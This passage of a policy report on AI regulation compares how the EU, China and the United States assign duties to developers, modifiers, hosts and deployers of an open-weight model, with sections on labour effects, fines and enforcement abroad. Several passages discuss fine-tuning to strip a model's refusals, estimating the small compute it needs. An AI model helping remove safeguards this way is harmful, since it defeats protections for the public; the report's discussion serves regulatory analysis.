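If employers mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, rules on dismissal don't address the main effect. Zhou could go to court because he had a contract and a letter ending it, but a graduate whose job was never advertised has no decision to challenge. The EU's hiring rules don't help the graduate either, because they cover how an employer chooses between applicants, not how many it hires. Stronger protection for permanent staff could also encourage the shift to flexible work that Liu, Zhang and Tian found, though they attribute it to lower labour costs.

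| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Framework 2.0's passage on labour | Voluntary | That officials regard job loss as a risk | What any company has done |
| China: rulings under the Labor Contract Law | In force, though typical cases don't bind later judges | Whether a dismissal was lawful | Vacancies that employers never advertise |
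| EU: high-risk rules for hiring and management | Due 2 December 2027 | Whether an employer's system meets the rules and workers knew about it | Jobs lost because AI does the work |
| California: ban on firing by AI alone | Adopted September 2026 | Whether a person took part in the decision | Whether the job should have gone |
| US: bill on reporting AI-related layoffs | Proposed | How many job changes employers attribute to AI | Effects that employers don't notice or admit |

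Monitoring can reveal a gap like the one the Stanford team found, but it can't show whether a particular person would have had a job without AI, and it doesn't compensate anyone. A government needs both monitoring and compensation. Monitoring should come first for young workers, because the right response depends on the cause. Retraining graduates for work less exposed to AI makes sense if AI has reduced demand for them, while subsidised apprenticeships would be more useful if remote work has made them harder to train.

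### Why a model-safety framework is a poor place for labour policy

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't include job loss among the four risks that signatories must always assess. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, injuries and property damage, but not job loss. These omissions are reasonable. Testers looking for weapons risks hope that a model will fail, but customers pay for the same useful work that could threaten jobs, so no developer could sensibly withhold a model because it does a task such as accounting well.

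Tests before release can still provide some warning. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. A high score on accounting tasks suggests that employers could automate some of them. It doesn't show how many employers will, whether cheaper accounting will bring in more customers, or what the accountants will do instead. These outcomes depend on thousands of separate, legal decisions after release. Framework 2.0's grading scheme comes a little closer to measuring them because it takes into account how widely people use a system, but it grades one application at a time, while job losses add up across many.

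Open-weight models may speed up these decisions, because a company can run one privately without paying the developer for each use. This would matter most to small businesses that can't afford a closed model and to hospitals or law firms that won't send their data to one. This is an inference, because none of the studies described here compares the effects of open and closed models on employment. Companies also have to pay for hardware and reorganise their work, which may slow adoption more than the price of the model does.

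Open release also makes the effects on employment harder to monitor. Anthropic regularly uses records of people's conversations with its Claude models to study which occupations' tasks they give the models, and publishes the results. The developer of a model that people download and run themselves doesn't have these records. As more companies run their own copies, governments will have to rely more on asking employers what they use AI for and whom they have stopped hiring.

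## Who must do what: developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers

Labour law can hold an employer responsible regardless of who trained the model. Rules on weapons misuse and loss of control have to divide duties among more parties, because different parties often modify, host and deploy a published model before anyone uses it.

The hypothetical model used earlier to compare thresholds has two trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes its weights under an MIT licence, and a European firm fine-tunes it into a tool for assessing loan applications. An American cloud company hosts the tool, and a bank in the EU uses it to help decide who gets a loan.

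| Party | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Binding: all model duties, including safety. Voluntary: Code of Practice | Binding: possibly export registration. Proposed: export licence. Voluntary: Framework 2.0 and its successor | No frontier-model duties below 10^26 FLOP |
| European modifier | No model duties unless the change is very large. Binding from December 2027: duties on makers of high-risk systems | Binding only if it serves the public in mainland China | No frontier-model duties |
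| American host | No model duties for hosting alone. From December 2027, possibly a distributor's duties for the finished tool | Binding only if it serves the public in mainland China | No frontier-model duties |
| Bank | Binding from December 2027: oversight, monitoring, logs and an impact assessment | No duties under the generative AI rules for internal use | Lending law, if it lends there |

### The developer

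The EU presumes that this model has systemic risk, so the MIT licence doesn't exempt its developer from any duties, including documentation, risk assessment and incident reporting. These duties apply whether or not the developer signs the Code of Practice.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider, so the responsibility stays with the developer.

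A developer could try to avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. The guidelines discuss a related case, in which a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for the European market. The developer normally remains the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead. That company might then have to assess the systemic risks of a very large model it didn't train. It is less clear whether such a ban would work for a public upload that people in the EU can download. Because it might, European firms have good reason to check a free model's licence before building on it.

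In China, a developer has more duties if it runs a public service than if it only publishes weights. Since August 2023, binding interim measures on generative AI have covered services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they probably don't cover a developer that only uploads weights. Such a developer might still have to register the export under Announcement 48.

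In the United States, the model is below the state thresholds, and the voluntary federal tests reportedly exclude open-weight models.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines propose a test based on compute. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original:

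(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a very large amount of fine-tuning. With 50 billion parameters active for each token, the European firm would have to train the model on about 13 trillion more tokens. On Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation, that would take roughly 2.2 million chip-hours and cost about $4.5 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Modification of the example model | Tokens | Compute | Compared with the threshold |
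|---|---|---|---|
| Further training to weaken refusals | 10 million | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | Less than a millionth |
| Retraining on a missing subject, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 9 × 10^19 FLOP | About 1/44,000 |
| Adapting the model to loan applications | 500 million | 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP | About 1/27,000 |
| Smallest change that reaches the threshold | 13.3 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Equal |

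The token counts in the first and third rows are illustrative, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the result. Someone could therefore remove the model's refusals, publish the altered copy and stay far below the threshold.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have discouraged people from modifying large models. The Commission admits that few modifications now reach a third of the original model's training compute and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

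The guidelines treat the compute test as only an indicator of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a model that can help with cyberattacks could well affect its systemic risk, so the European Commission might argue that a modifier who did this had become the provider despite using little compute. But a modifier who relied on the Commission's *General FAQ* would have a strong defence, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

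The guidelines leave responsibility for small changes mostly with the original developer. They justify the threshold partly on the grounds that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large would change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code of Practice expects safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks. That standard is demanding for an open-weight model because no known safeguard resists a determined modifier for long.

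There are other gaps. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The result is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the company doesn't become a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The original model is still below the threshold, so apparently neither has to carry out a safety assessment unless the Commission steps in. A series of companies could also each add a fifth of the original compute, doubling the total after five rounds without any of them reaching a third.

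If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The second threshold can be very strict. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier that knew this would have a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, while one that couldn't estimate it would have a threshold 33 times lower. Developers that publish their token counts therefore help modifiers avoid the lower threshold.

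For a model without systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. A modifier that crosses the threshold with the example model would have to notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

A test based on what a modification does would deal better with the removal of safeguards, but it would be hard to design. Many people who remove safeguards are researchers or hobbyists who couldn't carry out a full safety assessment. A lighter duty would make more sense, such as requiring anyone who publishes a copy with weakened safeguards to say so clearly. This wouldn't stop criminals, but it would warn honest companies before they built on the copy.

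The European firm has other duties because it sells a finished product. The AI Act classifies tools that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so from December 2027 the firm must manage the tool's risks, document it, design it for human oversight and have its compliance assessed before selling it. These duties apply no matter how little the firm fine-tuned the model.

### The host

The AI Act's current definition of "operator" lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but doesn't mention hosts (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A distributor is a company in the supply chain that makes an AI system available in the EU. Because the definition of a distributor refers to systems and doesn't mention models, a cloud company that offers a model's weights on their own in its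 catalogue probably isn't a distributor.

The finished lending tool is a system, though. If the American company sells the tool to European banks through its online marketplace, the company could count as a distributor, and from December 2027 it would have to check that the tool carries the required marking and documents. If the company only rents computers to the European firm, it probably has no duties under the Act. The company could therefore have different duties for two customers who run identical weights.

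The Act also leaves in place the EU's general rules on online intermediaries. Under these rules, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it has to act once it finds out. The rules work well for pirated films but are harder to apply to model weights, because the same file may be useful to both a hospital and a gang.

China puts much more responsibility on whoever offers an AI service to the public, including through a programming interface. If a Chinese cloud company put the example model into a public chatbot, it would have to register the service even though it hadn't trained the model. It would also have to stop illegal output, take steps to prevent it from recurring and report it to the authorities. A company whose app only calls a model that another company has registered can usually follow a simpler local procedure.

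Framework 2.0 advises checking third-party tools, keeping logs and watermarking output. The advice is voluntary, but it is sensible for a company that hosts open-weight models, because the developer can't do any of this after release. None of these Chinese rules would bind the American company while it served only European customers.

In the United States, the state laws on frontier models apply to developers, and no federal safety statute covers hosts. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The administration left office without finalising the rule, which wouldn't have required reports on customers who only ran a downloaded model.

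Hosts matter more as models grow. The example model, like Kimi K3, is too big for most people's own hardware. Anyone who wanted to misuse it would probably have to rent computing power, so a rule on cloud companies could reach them. Such a rule would not affect the small distilled models that run on a laptop.

### The bank

The bank has the most detailed duties in the chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the tool's instructions for use, monitor the tool, and assign oversight to competent people with real authority. If the bank controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool to help decide on their loans.

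If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. In a serious incident, it must contact the provider first, then the distributor and the authorities. The provider here is the European firm that sells the tool, so the bank can meet this duty without a reply from anyone in China. If the firm has gone out of business, the bank itself must follow the reporting rules that apply to providers.

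Banks already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, and complying with them automatically meets the Act's monitoring duty. A bank must also keep any of the system's logs under its control for at least six months. If the American cloud company holds the logs, whether anyone can examine them after a run of strange refusals depends on the bank's contract.

Before first using the tool, the bank must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. Most private companies don't have to do this, but those that use AI to assess creditworthiness do. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the tool, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it and how applicants can complain. The bank then sends the results to a national authority.

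None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Financial law already requires the bank to manage the risks of its technology suppliers, and data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about loans.

Because the model's weights are open, the bank could also download it and build the lending tool for its own use, without the European firm. It would then be both the system's provider and its deployer, and would have to meet both sets of duties. Similarly, a bank that buys a general-purpose assistant and starts using it to decide on loans takes on the provider's duties.

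A company that builds on a model needs information from the model's developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the Code must normally answer requests for documentation within 14 days. If a Chinese developer doesn't cooperate, a European firm building on its model can complain to the Commission. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that this channel is only for companies that build systems on someone else's model. The general complaints tool doesn't cover model developers' duties, so a bank that only uses the finished product can't formally complain through either channel that the developer has neglected those duties.

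Outside the EU, the bank's duties come mainly from older laws. A lender in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, whatever software it used. In China, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse such a decision if it was made entirely by software. Framework 2.0 also advises users on sensitive data and over-reliance, but following this advice is voluntary.

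### Fines and information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. A start-up that gives its models away and earns €20 million a year could in theory be fined three-quarters of its revenue, although the fine must be proportionate.

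Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or ignores a corrective measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer information requests, but the official text sets the same maximum for every breach.

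Companies were probably legally required to answer the Commission's first requests in August, although Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding. A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. But these requests concerned models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a questioner that requests would become mandatory in August.

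The safety and security requests covered how companies protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. Companies may find the question about monitoring the hardest to answer for an open-weight model.

The Commission may take a while to impose large fines. Christoph notes that it opened several cases under the EU's law on online platforms soon after the rules took effect but imposed no fines in the first year. The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety, while a report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. This applies to hosted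 products but not to open-weight models, which their developers have already given away.

The Commission faces political pressure both to enforce and to hold back. Soares reports that researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early, while President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A Chinese developer might look like an easier first target politically, but a fine would probably be harder to collect.

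National authorities will enforce the rules on the lending tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the Chinese developer had made both, the AI Office would supervise both.

### American penalties and the White House accord

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the state's frontier-AI law. In New York, penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. Even the original New York figures are modest for a company with billions in revenue, and publicity may deter it more. Illinois will add audits from 2028. If the auditors are independent, they could find out whether a company follows its published safety framework, which is difficult to judge from the outside.

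The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

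The accord may still have some effect, because employees and investors can hold a company to a public promise. But it has little to do with the chain in the example. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies. Its reported terms also suit a company supervising its own research much better than one hosting someone else's model.

### Reaching a developer with no local office

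The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider outside the EU must appoint an EU representative before doing so, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The representative has little power over the provider. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why, which leaves the Commission without its local contact.

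*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the first requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name the recipients, so it isn't clear whether any were Chinese. It can send a request to a company in Hangzhou. If the company ignores the request and the Commission fines it, the EU can collect the fine from any bank accounts or other assets the company has in Europe, but a Chinese court is unlikely to help enforce it.

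European privacy regulators have already had this problem. Several of them fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total. In October 2025, the campaign group noyb said the company had ignored the regulators.

DeepSeek is a closer precedent. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. These measures put pressure on the service through companies with European offices, but R1's weights remained available to download.

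How much a foreign developer has to lose therefore depends on its business. DeepSeek and Z.AI sell access to their models, and the Commission could threaten those sales because their larger customers want suppliers that comply with the law. A developer that only publishes weights and earns nothing in Europe has much less reason to respond and might never pay a fine. Staff could also give the Commission leverage. The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people who work with a model's provider, so an engineer abroad could report a safety test that the company had hidden.

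American states would have similar difficulties. A state could sue a foreign developer that did business there, but could realistically collect only from the developer's American assets. State laws don't cover the example model anyway. The federal government has stronger tools, such as sanctions, but using them is a foreign policy decision and doesn't require finding that a model is unsafe.

China mostly avoids the problem by regulating the service. If a Chinese company builds a public chatbot on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the company has to register the chatbot, and OpenAI has no duty under the interim measures. If a foreign company offers a service directly to the public in China and breaks the rules, the authorities can have the service blocked. This method controls what the public in China can use, but it doesn't give anyone abroad a reason to publish a safer model.

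### Where duties should fall

In April 2023, researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak argued that the EU should regulate general-purpose models as well as their applications. They thought that developers, who choose the data and the design, shouldn't be able to pass on responsibility with a standard disclaimer. CAICT later made a similar point about the risks that companies inherit from open models. The argument for holding developers responsible is very strong for weapons knowledge, because only they can leave the dangerous material out of training or decide not to publish the model. A bank that builds a lending tool on the model can't do either, and has no reason to test the tool for knowledge of virology.

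Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model, because it depends on the context of use. For example, a request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the sender is running a legitimate business or a scam. They concluded that the main defences should lie outside the model, such as in email filters. This is convincing for fraud and even more so for lending, because a developer in China can't know which applicants a European bank will turn down. A safe base model could still become part of an unfair lending system.

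Another practical argument for placing duties on hosts and deployers is that regulators can reach them. They have offices, customers and contracts, and they can switch a system off years after its developer has lost interest. But regulators can reach a deployer such as a bank because it has a reputation and a licence to protect, while the people most likely to misuse a model run their own copies and avoid careful hosts. If deployers carried all the duties, the burden would fall mostly on honest companies and hardly affect the worst users.

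California has tried to place more responsibility on developers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model could have become responsible for the result instead. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it didn't consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His objection makes sense for lending and hiring, where the setting creates most of the danger. It is weaker for weapons, because a terrorist could use a model to build one outside any regulated setting.

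The two sides are partly talking about different harms, so the same answer shouldn't apply to all of them. Developers should have to test for weapons and cyber capabilities before release, even if the law can't reach every developer, while the bank and the firm that sells the tool should have to protect loan applicants. The EU roughly follows this division. Its weakest point is the middle of the chain, where someone can remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered copy without taking on any duties, and the site that hosts the copy has no specific duty either.

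The repository is probably the best place to start. Hugging Face has an office in Paris and already sets rules for what people may upload. Regulators could require large repositories to label copies with weakened safeguards, keep records of who uploaded them and respond quickly to credible warnings about dangerous ones. Copies would still circulate elsewhere, and some legitimate researchers would face delays. But regulators can find the companies that run large repositories, and they wouldn't need the original developer's cooperation.
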